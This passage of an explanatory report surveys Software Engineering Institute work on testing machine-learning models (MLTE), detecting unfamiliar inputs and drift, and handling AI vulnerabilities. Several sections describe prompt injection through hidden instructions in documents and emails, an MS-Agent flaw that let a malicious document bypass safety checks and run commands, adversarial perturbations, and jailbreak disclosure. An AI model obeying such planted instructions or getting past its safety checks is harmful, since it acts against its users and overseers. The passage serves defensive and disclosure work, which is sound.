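Lewis and colleagues planned to turn the list into descriptors, which are machine-readable files that record facts about each part of a system. Other researchers had already proposed documentation for datasets and models, but they designed it for people choosing a model and mostly ignored the engineers and operators who would have to use the model.

The plan was to express each mismatch as a rule about the recorded facts. For example, the trained model's file might say that the model needs 6 gigabytes of memory, while the operational environment's file lists only 4 gigabytes available. A rule that the first number must not exceed the second would expose the problem before anyone installed the model. Other rules could require two data formats to be identical, or use a statistical test to detect drift between training and operational data.

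By late 2021 the SEI had seven descriptors, one for each category in the study, according to Ozkaya's slides. It later added an eighth for the data pipeline, the code that prepares data for the model, and renamed the task and purpose descriptor "system context". The SEI's *TEC*, an open-source tool, lets teams fill in the eight descriptors, share them and look for mismatches. The SEI had also planned to validate the descriptors in industry. No results from such a trial appear to be public, and neither the tool's documentation nor Lewis's 2024 slides name a project that has used it.

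Software can find a contradiction between two files, but not a mistake that both share. If the data scientist and the engineer both wrongly believe that the truck's laptop has 8 gigabytes of memory, the rule will pass. Somebody also has to fill in dozens of fields and keep them current, usually for another team's benefit. Teams enter much of the same information in a form as part of MLTE, but there the developers need it for their own tests, so they have more reason to get it right.

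### How MLTE works

MLTE began with students at Carnegie Mellon who went on to work at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center in Pittsburgh. In *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, one of them, Dotterrer, describes the aim as bringing some of the rigor of traditional software engineering to machine learning. An SEI team now develops MLTE. The original paper, *MLTEing Models* by Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), has authors from the Army center, West Point, the SEI and Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. It sets out a five-step process supported by a Python library.

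The process begins with a negotiation in which the model's developers and the people who will own and use the system choose a measure of accuracy and a baseline the model has to beat. In the current version, they record these choices on a Negotiation Card. The MLTE documentation illustrates the card with a model that finds recordings of a particular person's voice. The goal is accuracy above 90 percent, and the baseline is human accuracy of about 60 percent. The card also describes the consequences of each kind of error. A false match makes an analyst listen to a recording unnecessarily, while a missed match could hide information crucial to an investigation. Other fields cover the data, who may use it, and the computers the model will run on.

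In the next step, internal model testing, the developers train a model, measure it against the baseline, and repeat until it performs well enough. MLTE lets them experiment freely at this stage because nobody can know at the outset how accurate a model will get. If the model falls short, the current process has them check whether the card needs to change before they retrain.

A second negotiation then covers the model's qualities other than accuracy. The owners might need answers within five seconds, equal performance for different groups of speakers, or a limit on computing costs. Maffey and colleagues call each such quality a property, and the agreed list a specification. They place this negotiation after the initial testing so that both sides already know roughly what the model can do.

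In the fourth step, system-dependent model testing, the developers collect evidence on each property. A measurement is code that collects data, such as how long the model takes to answer. A validator compares the result with the acceptable range and records a pass or a failure. If the model takes 6.2 seconds and the limit is 5, it fails on that property, however accurate its answers were. The developers can bring in results from any other testing library, so they can keep the tools they already use.

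Finally, the software assembles the requirements and results into a report that an engineer or a program manager can read. The developers also keep the test code and data so another team can repeat the tests or add to them. For example, when a contractor delivers the model, the government's engineers can rerun the contractor's tests on data the contractor has never seen.

The current MLTE documentation, for version 2.6.0, keeps this order but treats negotiation as continuous. Stakeholders who aren't satisfied with the results negotiate again over whether the requirements were realistic and whether the model needs more work. This is sensible because people often expect more from a model than their data can support, but it can be abused. A developer whose model scores 84 percent can argue that the required 90 was never realistic, and a manager with a deadline may agree. The final report would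 then show a pass. A reviewer should ask for the original figure, the revised one and the name of whoever accepted the change.

### From a vague wish to a test

People in a negotiation tend to say that a model should be "fast" or "robust", which nobody can test. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with quality attribute scenarios, which come from software architecture. A quality attribute is a measurable property of a system other than its function, such as speed or security. A scenario describes one concrete event in which that property matters, and it has six parts.

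The main example is an app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. The table uses the fields on the Negotiation Card to break down the requirement that the app work equally well throughout the garden.

| Part | In the garden | What it gives the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Fairness across locations | The kind of test to look for |
| Source | The flower identification app | The format and path of the inputs |
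| Stimulus | A picture taken at the garden | The test photos, labeled by location |
| Environment | Normal operations | The conditions to reproduce |
| Response | The model identifies the flower | The output to record |
| Response measure | Correct at least 90% of the time in every location | The calculation and the pass mark |

Software architects usually list the artifact, meaning the thing that receives the stimulus, as one of the six parts. In MLTE the artifact is always the model, so the card has a field for the quality instead.

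Filling in the parts makes people notice what they haven't decided. For the vehicle detector, "must work in bad weather" doesn't specify whether the images come from a drone or a satellite, how thick the haze is, or how many missed vehicles are too many. A data scientist usually can't answer the last question but an analyst can, so both need to take part.

### Ninety percent in every part of the garden

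The fairness requirement applies to each section of the garden separately, and a pooled score would not test it. Suppose the team has 1,000 photos from three sections:

| Section | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose garden | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Meadow | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Alpine house | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 927 | 92.7% |

The pooled score is well above 90 percent, but visitors to the alpine house get a wrong answer two times in five. The pooled score doesn't show this failure because most of the photos come from the rose garden. A vehicle detector could fail in the same way if most of its test images showed desert and the next operation took place in a forest.

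Testing by section gives less certain results because each section has fewer photos. A model that gets 90 of 100 alpine photos right passes, but a 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 83 to 94 percent. A good model can also fail by chance. If a garden has ten sections with 100 test photos each, a model whose true accuracy is 92 percent in every section would score below 90 in at least one, and so fail, about 85 percent of the time. A team that wants a reliable result has to collect more photos from the small sections or agree beforehand how much uncertainty it will accept.

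### Memory and processor limits

The model has to run on the small, cheap devices that the garden lends its visitors, which have 512 megabytes of memory. Brower-Sinning and colleagues also limit it to 30 percent of the processor. A data scientist who tested only accuracy would not know whether a model met these limits.

A model could easily exceed the memory limit. One with 100 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up about 400 megabytes. That leaves 112 megabytes for the operating system, the app, the photo and the model's intermediate calculations, so the device would probably run out of memory. Storing each parameter in one byte cuts the model to about 100 megabytes but usually makes it less accurate, and the team would have to repeat the fairness test on the smaller version.

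The tests have to run on the garden's own devices, because 30 percent of a workstation's processor is far more computing power than 30 percent of a cheap handheld's. The team also has to agree on whether the figure limits average or peak use. A model might average 20 percent over a minute but use the whole processor for the half second after each photo, and the visitor would notice the app freeze.

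### The trouble with the blur test

Visitors take blurry photos, so another requirement is that the model should identify flowers in blurred images at the same rate as in sharp ones. In the paper, the model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two rates. This is a common mistake, because a significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the rates were equal. If the data would not be surprising, the rates may be equal, or the team may have too few photos to detect a difference.

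Suppose the model correctly identifies 92 of 100 sharp photos and 84 of 100 blurred ones. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the difference is not significant and the model passes. But the data are compatible with a true drop in accuracy of as much as 17 percentage points. With 1,000 photos of each kind and the same two rates, the p-value would be far below 0.001 and the model would fail, so a team can improve its chance of passing by testing less.

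Reversing the burden of proof fixes this. The negotiators first agree on the largest loss they can tolerate, say three percentage points, and the model passes only if the data rule out a bigger one. With 2,000 photos of each kind and scores of 92 percent on sharp photos and 91 percent on blurred ones, the team could be 95 percent confident that blur lowers the score by no more than about 2.5 points, and the model would pass. With the same scores but only 100 photos of each kind, it would rightly fail for lack of evidence. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug regulators have long used it to compare a new treatment with an old one. If the team makes the blurred photos from the sharp ones, it can compare them pair by pair and will need fewer photos.

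MLTE would support the better test without changes, because users write their own validators. The process requires a team to state a pass mark and keep the evidence, but someone on the team still has to know enough statistics to choose a good pass mark. The mistake is also easy to copy, because the tool's designers expect developers to reuse one another's test code.

### What users have reported

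When Maffey and colleagues introduced MLTE in 2023, they had not yet evaluated it with practitioners but planned to do so through an interview study. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that users said MLTE helped them test more than accuracy and find failures early in development. The feedback came from one unnamed organization. The paper doesn't report how many failures were found with and without the tool, so readers can't tell whether MLTE caught problems that the same engineers would have missed.

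The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center is the only MLTE user the SEI has identified. According to Lewis's 2024 slides, the center helped develop MLTE and uses it to build its own models, "with very positive feedback and results". It may well be the unnamed organization in the paper. The SEI announced the tool in October 2024 in a press release carried by the trading platform Webull, *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation*, and researchers from both organizations discussed it in a 2025 SEI podcast, *Improving Machine Learning Test and Evaluation with MLTE*. Regular use by an Army unit is evidence in the tool's favor, since many research tools never reach regular use. But people who helped build a tool are likely to judge it favorably, and they already know how to use it. A better trial would give it to a program office that had no part in its design.

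Lewis also described plans for an extension called Continuum, which could produce firmer evidence. The contractor tests a military system first, then government engineers carry out developmental testing, and finally military users try the system under realistic conditions in operational testing. Separate organizations run these three rounds and often don't share results. When a system fails its operational tests because of the model, the program may have to collect new data and retrain, which causes long delays. Continuum would carry MLTE's requirements, test code and evidence through all three rounds, so that each organization could build on the previous one's work.

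The project's goal is to shorten the time between the end of developmental testing and the end of operational testing. A program office could measure that, although no figures appear to be public yet. A shorter time would not by itself show that a system is better, because the SEI hopes to save time partly by dropping operational tests that earlier evidence makes unnecessary. The figure would mean more alongside a count of the defects that users find after fielding.

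### Thirty attributes to choose from

The SEI team's *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives negotiators a fuller list of qualities to consider. It notes that the international standard for AI quality mixes properties of a model with properties of the system around it, such as co-existence, the ability to share a computer without slowing down other programs. A model's developers can't test co-existence by themselves, but they can test a limit on memory or response time that the system's designers derive from it.

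The team began with 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies. Through card sorting, they merged duplicates into 80 groups, discarded attributes that engineers could not test on the model and its supporting code alone, and arrived at 30 attributes in seven categories. The categories range from familiar concerns, such as consistency and continued operation, to a model's ethical and social effects. The team left out scalability, one of the SEI's three pillars, because they unanimously considered it a property of the wider system. This supports the view that scalability has less to do with AI than the other two pillars do.

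MLTE now uses this list to guide negotiations and to organize its test catalog, a shared library of test code. By 2026 the version of the catalog supplied with the tool had at least one example for every attribute, although a page in the MLTE documentation still describes the catalog as under development.

To validate the list, the researchers surveyed invited practitioners from three organizations in August and September 2025 and received 22 complete responses. One organization was a "software-focused research institute", a description that would fit the SEI. All 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes when testing a model reveals more problems, and more kinds of problems, earlier. Just over half had at most read about quality attributes, so many were agreeing without having seen this happen.

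The survey also asked which properties people test. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19 percent of the answers, followed by inference quality, response time and bias at about 6 percent each. The question was worded "do you (or should you)", so the answers mix what respondents test with what they think they should test, and about four in five concerned something other than accuracy. This makes the answers weak support for Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that most testing stops at accuracy. The difficulty ratings are more informative. Respondents rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest attribute to test, and memory use and response time as among the easiest. Teams are likely to start with the easy tests, in which case an MLTE report could list many passed tests and still contain little about security.

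### Large language models and agents

The Negotiation Card and the garden example date from work on models that classify things, where a tester can usually look up the right answer. The 2025 survey was partly meant to find out whether the approach also applies to LLMs. Respondents said 70 percent of the 44 properties they had named need testing in both kinds of model. They listed seven as more relevant to LLMs, including confabulation (stating invented facts), coherence and output sanitization (removing unsafe content from answers).

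The scenario format works reasonably well for an LLM. For example, an analyst might ask a question about a set of reports during normal operations, and the model might have to cite the correct passage at least 95 percent of the time. Deciding whether each answer is right is harder. Respondents named the lack of reliable correct answers to check against as one of the main remaining obstacles, especially for LLMs. One added that testers can never be sure their questions weren't in an LLM's training data. An agency can reduce that risk by using private test questions, but it has to pay experts to write the answers too.

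Agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks by using other software, are a harder case. Lewis and colleagues define the thing under test as the code that prepares inputs, the trained model and, optionally, code that reformats its output. This definition fits a model that summarizes a report, but it is a poor fit for an agent that reads files, runs commands and chooses its next step from the results, because a series of steps can cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. A team could write a scenario for a whole task, such as one in which the agent is asked to archive old files and must not delete any. But whether the agent passes would depend heavily on the tools and permissions around the model, and the quality model leaves out anything that engineers can test only on the whole system.

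No version of MLTE for agents appears to be public. The team says it next plans to run a larger evaluation of the quality model, study how people use it inside MLTE, and develop a similar list of attributes for data.

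## Unfamiliar inputs, attacks and vulnerability reports

MLTE can show that a model met its agreed requirements on data collected in advance. In service, the model will also receive inputs that were not in that data, including some from people who want it to fail. The SEI's robust and secure pillar covers both unfamiliar inputs and attacks. The two need different defenses because an attacker can study a defense and work around it.

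### A desert model in the snow

*Out of Distribution Detection*, a Software Engineering Institute (SEI) post by Heim and Frank, describes a surveillance system trained to identify vehicles in the desert. When deployed in snowy mountains, it begins to misidentify civilian vehicles as military targets. According to the post, which names no actual system, SEI staff regularly encounter such problems in their defense work.

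An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a model learned from, but the term is hard to define precisely. Almost nothing would qualify if it meant only inputs with zero probability of appearing in the training data, because the usual statistical distributions, such as the normal curve, give every value some probability. In practice, engineers use the term in two ways. It can mean an input from a different population, on which the model performs unexpectedly, as when a facial recognition system trained on adults is given a child's face. It can also mean an input that would be extremely rare in the training data, such as a tank moving at 200 miles per hour.

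The two meanings don't always apply to the same input. A truck on a snowy road may be very rare in the training data, yet the model may still recognize it, in which case nobody needs a warning. To find out whether snow causes errors, the team needs correctly labeled snowy images, which it usually doesn't have.

A model's confidence score is a poor warning that an input is unfamiliar. Many classifiers divide their confidence among the categories they were trained on. One trained only on trucks, tanks and buses has to put a snowmobile in one of those categories, and may label it a truck with a score of 0.95.

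### How engineers look for unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors use only the data, without the model. Density estimation, for example, estimates how common each kind of input was in training, then flags any input whose probability falls below a cutoff. Statisticians have mature methods for doing this with tables of a few columns. It is much harder with images and sensor readings, which have far more dimensions, and someone still has to choose the cutoff.

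Engineers can also build the warning into the model. In learning with rejection, they train it to output "I don't know" when its uncertainty is high. Another method is to train several models separately and compare their outputs. If five detectors give the same object very different scores, the object is probably unlike those in their training data. Running five detectors takes about five times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have.

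The easiest approach is to add a check to an existing model, which requires no new training. Engineers can flag any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, though this would miss the snowmobile, or they can look for odd patterns in the model's internal calculations. The Software Engineering Institute calls such methods "somewhat heuristic" and warns that their assumptions may not hold.

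Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose 40,000 images arrive each day and 1 percent of them are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would raise 360 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones. Only about 15 percent of its warnings would be right, and it would still miss 40 unfamiliar images. Raising the threshold would give analysts fewer false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through.

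### Drift

Operational data can also change as a whole without any single input looking strange, which engineers call data drift. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and in winter the average rises to 0.55. A single image at 0.55 is ordinary. But the average of 400 images has a standard error of only about 0.005, so an average of 0.55 is ten standard errors too high, and a statistical test would detect the change.

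It is hard to tell which input changes matter because nobody labels most images in service. The team therefore can't measure the model's accuracy directly and has to rely on substitutes such as brightness. Portend, an open-source SEI toolset, helps engineers simulate drift in a model's data and choose metrics that would detect it in operation. For example, a team could add haze to its test images in steps, record how quickly accuracy falls, and keep the metric that gives the earliest warning. This is better than guessing, but it prepares the team only for the changes it has simulated.

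Metrics that monitor inputs will also miss a change in what the inputs mean. If an enemy starts moving launchers in ordinary civilian trucks, the images will look the same and the detector will still correctly label the trucks as trucks, but its output will now be misleading for the mission.

### One number for misplaced confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from being well calibrated, that is, from being right as often as its confidence scores imply. Testers sort its predictions into groups by confidence and find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

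ECE = sum over all groups of (predictions in the group ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them, its mean confidence is 95 percent but only 80 percent are correct, a gap of 0.15. For the other 40, its mean confidence is 60 percent and 55 percent are correct, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Most of the error comes from the predictions with the highest scores, which a busy analyst is least likely to check.

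A low ECE can be misleading. If a model gives every detection a score of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help anyone decide which detections to check. ECE also depends on how testers group the scores. More importantly, testers need the correct answers to calculate it, so it describes the model only on labeled data. A detector with an excellent ECE on desert images could be badly overconfident in snow. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022) presented SEI research on the broader problem of measuring a model's uncertainty and reasoning about it.

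The Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that every out-of-distribution detector relies on assumptions about what counts as normal, that engineers can seldom verify those assumptions for every possible setting, and that probably no method will always catch an unreliable prediction. It therefore recommends these detectors as a last line of defense, behind rigorous testing, monitors for known kinds of failure, and a careful account of the conditions the designers had in mind. It adds that an adversary might craft inputs to fool both the model and the detector.

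### Learn, do, reveal

Like Gaston, other SEI researchers divide attacks into those that make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. CPS-VO's *The Challenge of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a summary of an SEI post, explains that developers usually concentrate on a model's performance and leave security until later. An adversary can exploit this by manipulating the model, its data or both.

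The table gives one example of each kind for the vehicle detector, with the closest category in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

| The model is made to | Example | Closest NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the wrong thing | An intruder adds mislabeled images to the training data, and the detector learns to ignore one type of truck | Poisoning |
| Do the wrong thing | A driver puts a pattern on a truck's roof that makes a sound detector miss it | Evasion |
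| Reveal the wrong thing | An outsider sends many queries to work out whether a secret image was in the training data | Privacy attack |

The SEI's version is easy to remember and helps a team choose the right defense. Engineers have to control who can alter the training data to stop a model from learning the wrong thing. They can stop it from revealing secrets by limiting who may query it and how much detail its answers contain.

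NIST's more detailed taxonomy separates models that predict or classify from those that generate text or images. It also classifies attacks by the stage of development at which they happen and by what the attacker knows and can do. It includes attacks on availability, such as inputs that make a model run too slowly to be useful, which don't fit easily under learn, do or reveal. For generative models it adds misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions to obtain harmful help. Whether the model has then done "the wrong thing" depends on whether it is judged by what the developer wants or what the user wants.

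Prompt injection falls into more than one of the SEI's groups, because a successful injection could make an assistant both take an unwanted action and reveal private data. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) warned that attackers hide instructions in documents, emails and websites that an AI tool can read, and that this exploits a basic limitation of current LLMs. An LLM receives its user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and may follow a command in the document.

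### Small changes with large effects

Attacks that make a model do the wrong thing can be very hard to see. Over small ranges, a model's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of about 0.01. If random noise changes each pixel by 0.02, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If an attacker chooses each change to move the score in the same direction, it moves by 2, a hundred times as much. Tests with ordinary noise would not reveal this weakness.

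The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the part of the SEI that handles reports of software vulnerabilities, published a note on the problem in March 2020. It traced the problem to gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. An attacker can alter an input to a model trained this way by less than any chosen small amount and still get a different label of the attacker's choosing. The known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. In one demonstration on a closed road, stickers on the surface made a Tesla change lanes.

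The note used a form designed for flaws in products, but this flaw was in a technique that almost everyone in the field was using. As a result, the note lists no vendor and its severity fields are blank.

### Why nobody can simply patch a model

When an ordinary program accepts a dangerous input, programmers can often fix it by changing a few lines of code, and testers can confirm that the old attack no longer works. A trained model has no faulty line to change. Engineers can retrain it on examples of the attack, which CERT/CC called the only well-tested defense. They must then test the whole model again, the model often loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker can still look for another alteration that works. CERT/CC dismissed two other defenses, cleaning up the inputs and hiding the information that attackers use, because they fail against an adversary who knows about them.

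Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion after considering how existing disclosure policies would apply to typical machine learning flaws. Patches for these flaws are often incomplete and either expensive or considerably harmful to performance, and some vendors can't or won't apply them. CSET recommends that public notices emphasize mitigations (steps that limit the damage) over patches.

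AI models do differ from conventional software in how well their flaws can be fixed, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have studied images altered to fool models for more than a decade, with little progress on making models robust to them. They also give two examples of conventional flaws that nobody can fully patch. Spectre is a weakness in the design of modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure but too widely used to replace. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder and adds other layers of protection.

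An agency could likewise compare the vehicle detector's results with radar, restrict who can send images to the model, and require a person to confirm any detection that would lead to a strike. These measures leave the flaw in place but make it less useful to an attacker. Open-weight models are harder to protect because their developers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### From a private report to a public notice

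The Software Engineering Institute's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) does work for AI similar to that of CERT/CC. CERT/CC, created in 1988, was the world's first computer security incident response team, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. AISIRT began partial operations in August 2023 and became fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Its staff include network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat researchers, and it can call on specialists from the university and trusted companies. It focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use.

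*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) divides vulnerability handling into six stages: discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Suppose a researcher discovers that an AI assistant follows commands hidden in the files it summarizes. The researcher submits a report through CERT/CC's website, and it goes into VINCE, CERT/CC's case management platform. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT then check whether the flaw is real and which products have it.

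If the staff confirm the report, they contact the affected companies, and everyone keeps the details private while the companies work on a fix. CERT/CC usually publishes a note about the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, but it makes exceptions for unusual cases. It can also assign the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that defenders can all refer to the same problem. Users then install the fix or take other precautions. Forty-five days may be enough to correct a few lines of code, but it is a short time to retrain and retest a large model, and Sinha and colleagues expect some AI flaws to need longer.

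To assign CVE numbers, engineers also need to know what they are numbering. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a product or protocol, as Spring and colleagues explain, and categories of flaw belong in a separate list. If CERT/CC gave a number to the weakness in gradient descent, that number would apply to a huge range of neural networks, and defenders would learn very little from it. Numbering each trained model's flaws separately would be more informative but could produce thousands of entries for one weakness, since developers often build new models by modifying existing ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack on it as a separate vulnerability, which is how the two lists already work for software.

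### What the response team has published

The SEI does not appear to publish how many AI reports AISIRT receives, how many it confirms or how long fixes take. In an early interview, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the head of the SEI's CERT division told Federal News Network of "numerous reports" about tampered data, attacks on algorithms, and hardware and software defects, and of other reports about people scanning AI systems to learn how they worked. All were under embargo at the time. Confidentiality is normal at that stage, but outsiders cannot judge whether the team is effective without at least annual totals.

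One CERT/CC note describes several flaws in the internal tools of The Librarian, an AI assistant that manages people's email, calendars and documents. The affected tools included one for viewing documents and one for fetching web pages. Another note, from March 2026, concerns MS-Agent, software for building AI agents. According to VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*, the tool that runs commands for the agent did not properly clean untrusted input, and attackers could bypass its default safety checks. An agent that read a malicious document might therefore run harmful commands on its host computer.

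In both cases the weakness was in ordinary software around the model, where a programmer can fix it. This agrees with the lessons that Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of the SEI drew after AISIRT's first six months or so. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they told a 2024 security conference that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout the system, and that tools for finding them were not yet good enough. The published cases may overrepresent flaws in ordinary software, though, because a flaw with an identifiable product and a fix is much easier to write up than a weakness in a model's training.

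Many flaws probably never reach the team. McIlvenny says reporters often tell only one vendor, which may not know that other companies' products share the problem. In July 2026 the SEI and its partners introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can fill in a form to report an AI flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reporters can choose to send the form to developers, government agencies or VINCE. The SEI's staff can then look for the same flaw across many products, which a single vendor has little reason to do.

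Better reporting forms will not make a developer act on a report. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes reporting ways around the safeguards of leading models. Developers listened, but they disputed the severity of findings, set their own timetables and did not guarantee a response. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite reporting route for such findings, and their reward programs for weapons-related findings required nondisclosure agreements. CERT/CC can put some pressure on a company by publishing a vulnerability, but it cannot order a fix.

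In October 2026, NSA, NIST and other agencies also issued recommended practices for preparing for and managing incidents related to what they call super intelligence (NSA, 2026).

### Should AI have its own red teams?

A red team imitates an adversary's attack so that defenders can find weaknesses before a real adversary does. Cybersecurity firms and government agencies have done this for decades. AI developers have adopted the term more recently, often for people who try to make a model produce something harmful. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialized form of cyber red-teaming, with joint teams that attack whole systems.

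Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest route. Someone who wants an agency's secret images will not extract them from the vehicle detector if the storage server has a weak password. Another attacker might combine both kinds of attack by breaking into the server to plant false training data. A team that tests only the model would miss the weak password, and one that tests only the server might not realize how valuable the training data was.

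Sinha and colleagues also use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported standard steps such as agreeing on rules beforehand or scanning the system for weak points. The review describes what researchers publish more than what working teams do, since many red teams work under contracts that keep their findings secret.

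According to Sinha and colleagues, AI teams could learn three habits from cyber teams. Cyber teams model a particular adversary's goals and resources before they start. They agree on written rules with the system's owner, covering legal protection, forbidden actions and what happens to the findings. They also share well-maintained tools, whereas many AI attack tools are abandoned research code. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but for lack of coordination Google later released models with the same weakness.

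AI specialists would bring knowledge that cyber teams lack. Models can fail in rare situations that nobody predicted, and often nobody can explain why a particular failure happened. Sinha and colleagues also want joint teams to consult outside experts on some risks, such as psychologists on harm to users' mental health or virologists on models giving help with biological weapons.

Those who favor separate institutions think this forces AI into a framework built for something else. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that the disclosure process for software works well but faces unique difficulties with machine learning. It proposes a dedicated process for AI flaws that covers more than security. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also finds fundamental differences between AI security and cybersecurity. It raises questions that software reporting has not settled for AI, including how to protect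 trade secrets in data and models, who is responsible for a flaw, and what a report must contain for others to learn from it. It proposes an independent body to monitor reporting and advise those affected.

Sinha and colleagues answer that AI and software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if they are different kinds of things. This is convincing for an AI agent with access to files and commands, as the MS-Agent case shows, but less convincing for failures without an attacker. The detector that was trained on desert images and misreads snowy ones could get civilians killed, but nobody has violated a security policy, and a team imitating an enemy might never think to test for the failure. A bias against one group of users raises the same problem.

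Six of the paper's seven authors were at Carnegie Mellon, three of them at the SEI, which already runs a disclosure center and would keep its central role under their proposal. Dempsey and Grotto, writing from Stanford, also favor applying existing disclosure policy to AI in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. Sinha and colleagues offer no trial in which a joint team found more than separate teams with the same time and money, although an agency could run one. In the meantime, FLARE-AI is a sensible compromise because it accepts reports of many kinds of flaw and sends security reports to people who already know how to handle them.

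### Security research in 2026

The SEI's recent security work extends beyond attacks on models. In January 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Researchers Rethink Cybersecurity for Modern Defense* described efforts to modernize the protection of real-time defense systems. Older networks trusted anyone who got inside, which is no longer safe. But practices designed for office computers can't simply be moved to military hardware, because each extra check takes time and some of these systems have only milliseconds to respond.

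The institute also helps build AI for defenders. In April, Carnegie Mellon University reported that an SEI project lead, a developer and an engineer had helped Major Gabrielle Nesburg turn a concept for AI agents into an operational prototype, working closely with people in intelligence and defensive cyber operations. Such agents have to read material that attackers control, so their builders also face the prompt injection problem.

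On September 21, *SEI Defines Framework for National Security Cyber Research* (2026) announced a broader plan, citing foreign governments' footholds in critical infrastructure and the effect of new AI tools. SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, describes the framework as a set of research priorities for strengthening national security missions. The framework gives cybersecurity something close to the public research agenda that the NSCAI had expected from the AI engineering initiative.

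## Measuring whether operators trust a system as much as it deserves

Even when engineers have tested and protected a model well, the outcome of a mission depends on what the operator does with its output. An analyst who has watched the vehicle detector succeed all summer may stop checking its results, even when the weather worsens. Another may ignore it for good after one embarrassing false alarm. Neither analyst has calibrated trust, the goal of the SEI's human-centered pillar, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability under current conditions warrants. The institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office started the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to work out how to measure this trust.

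### Reliability, stated trust and reliance

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) treats trust as a state of mind and trustworthiness as a property of the system that depends on the user's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk. Overtrust means trusting a system more than it deserves, and undertrust means trusting it less. Both cause problems in the field. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) links underuse to weaker mission performance and over-reliance to misplaced confidence and poor oversight.

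Testers can measure a system's reliability by comparing its outputs with the right answers, and an operator's stated trust with a questionnaire. To measure reliance, they have to watch what the operator does. Stated trust and reliance often differ. An operator may report little trust in a classifier and still accept nearly everything it produces because there is no time to check. Another may praise it but recheck every result because a commander ordered it.

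How much an operator should trust a system also depends on the operator's own skill. In slides from 2022, Taylor used a definition by Okamura and Yamada that compares the system's chance of success, the user's estimate of that chance, and the user's chance of success without help. Users undertrust the system when they believe it is worse than they are but it is actually better, and overtrust it when they believe it is better but it is actually worse.

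### An operator in clear weather and in fog

Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog, and its operator accepts 85 percent of its outputs in both. If the operator cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, 1,000 outputs in each kind of weather divide as follows.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the operator accepts | 765 | 510 |
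| Wrong, and the operator accepts | 85 | 340 |
| Correct, but the operator rejects | 135 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the operator rejects | 15 | 60 |

The operator behaves identically in both conditions but accepts four times as many errors in fog. With better judgment about individual outputs, all 850 accepted outputs could in principle be correct in clear weather. In fog, only 600 outputs are correct, so anyone who accepts 850 must accept at least 250 wrong ones.

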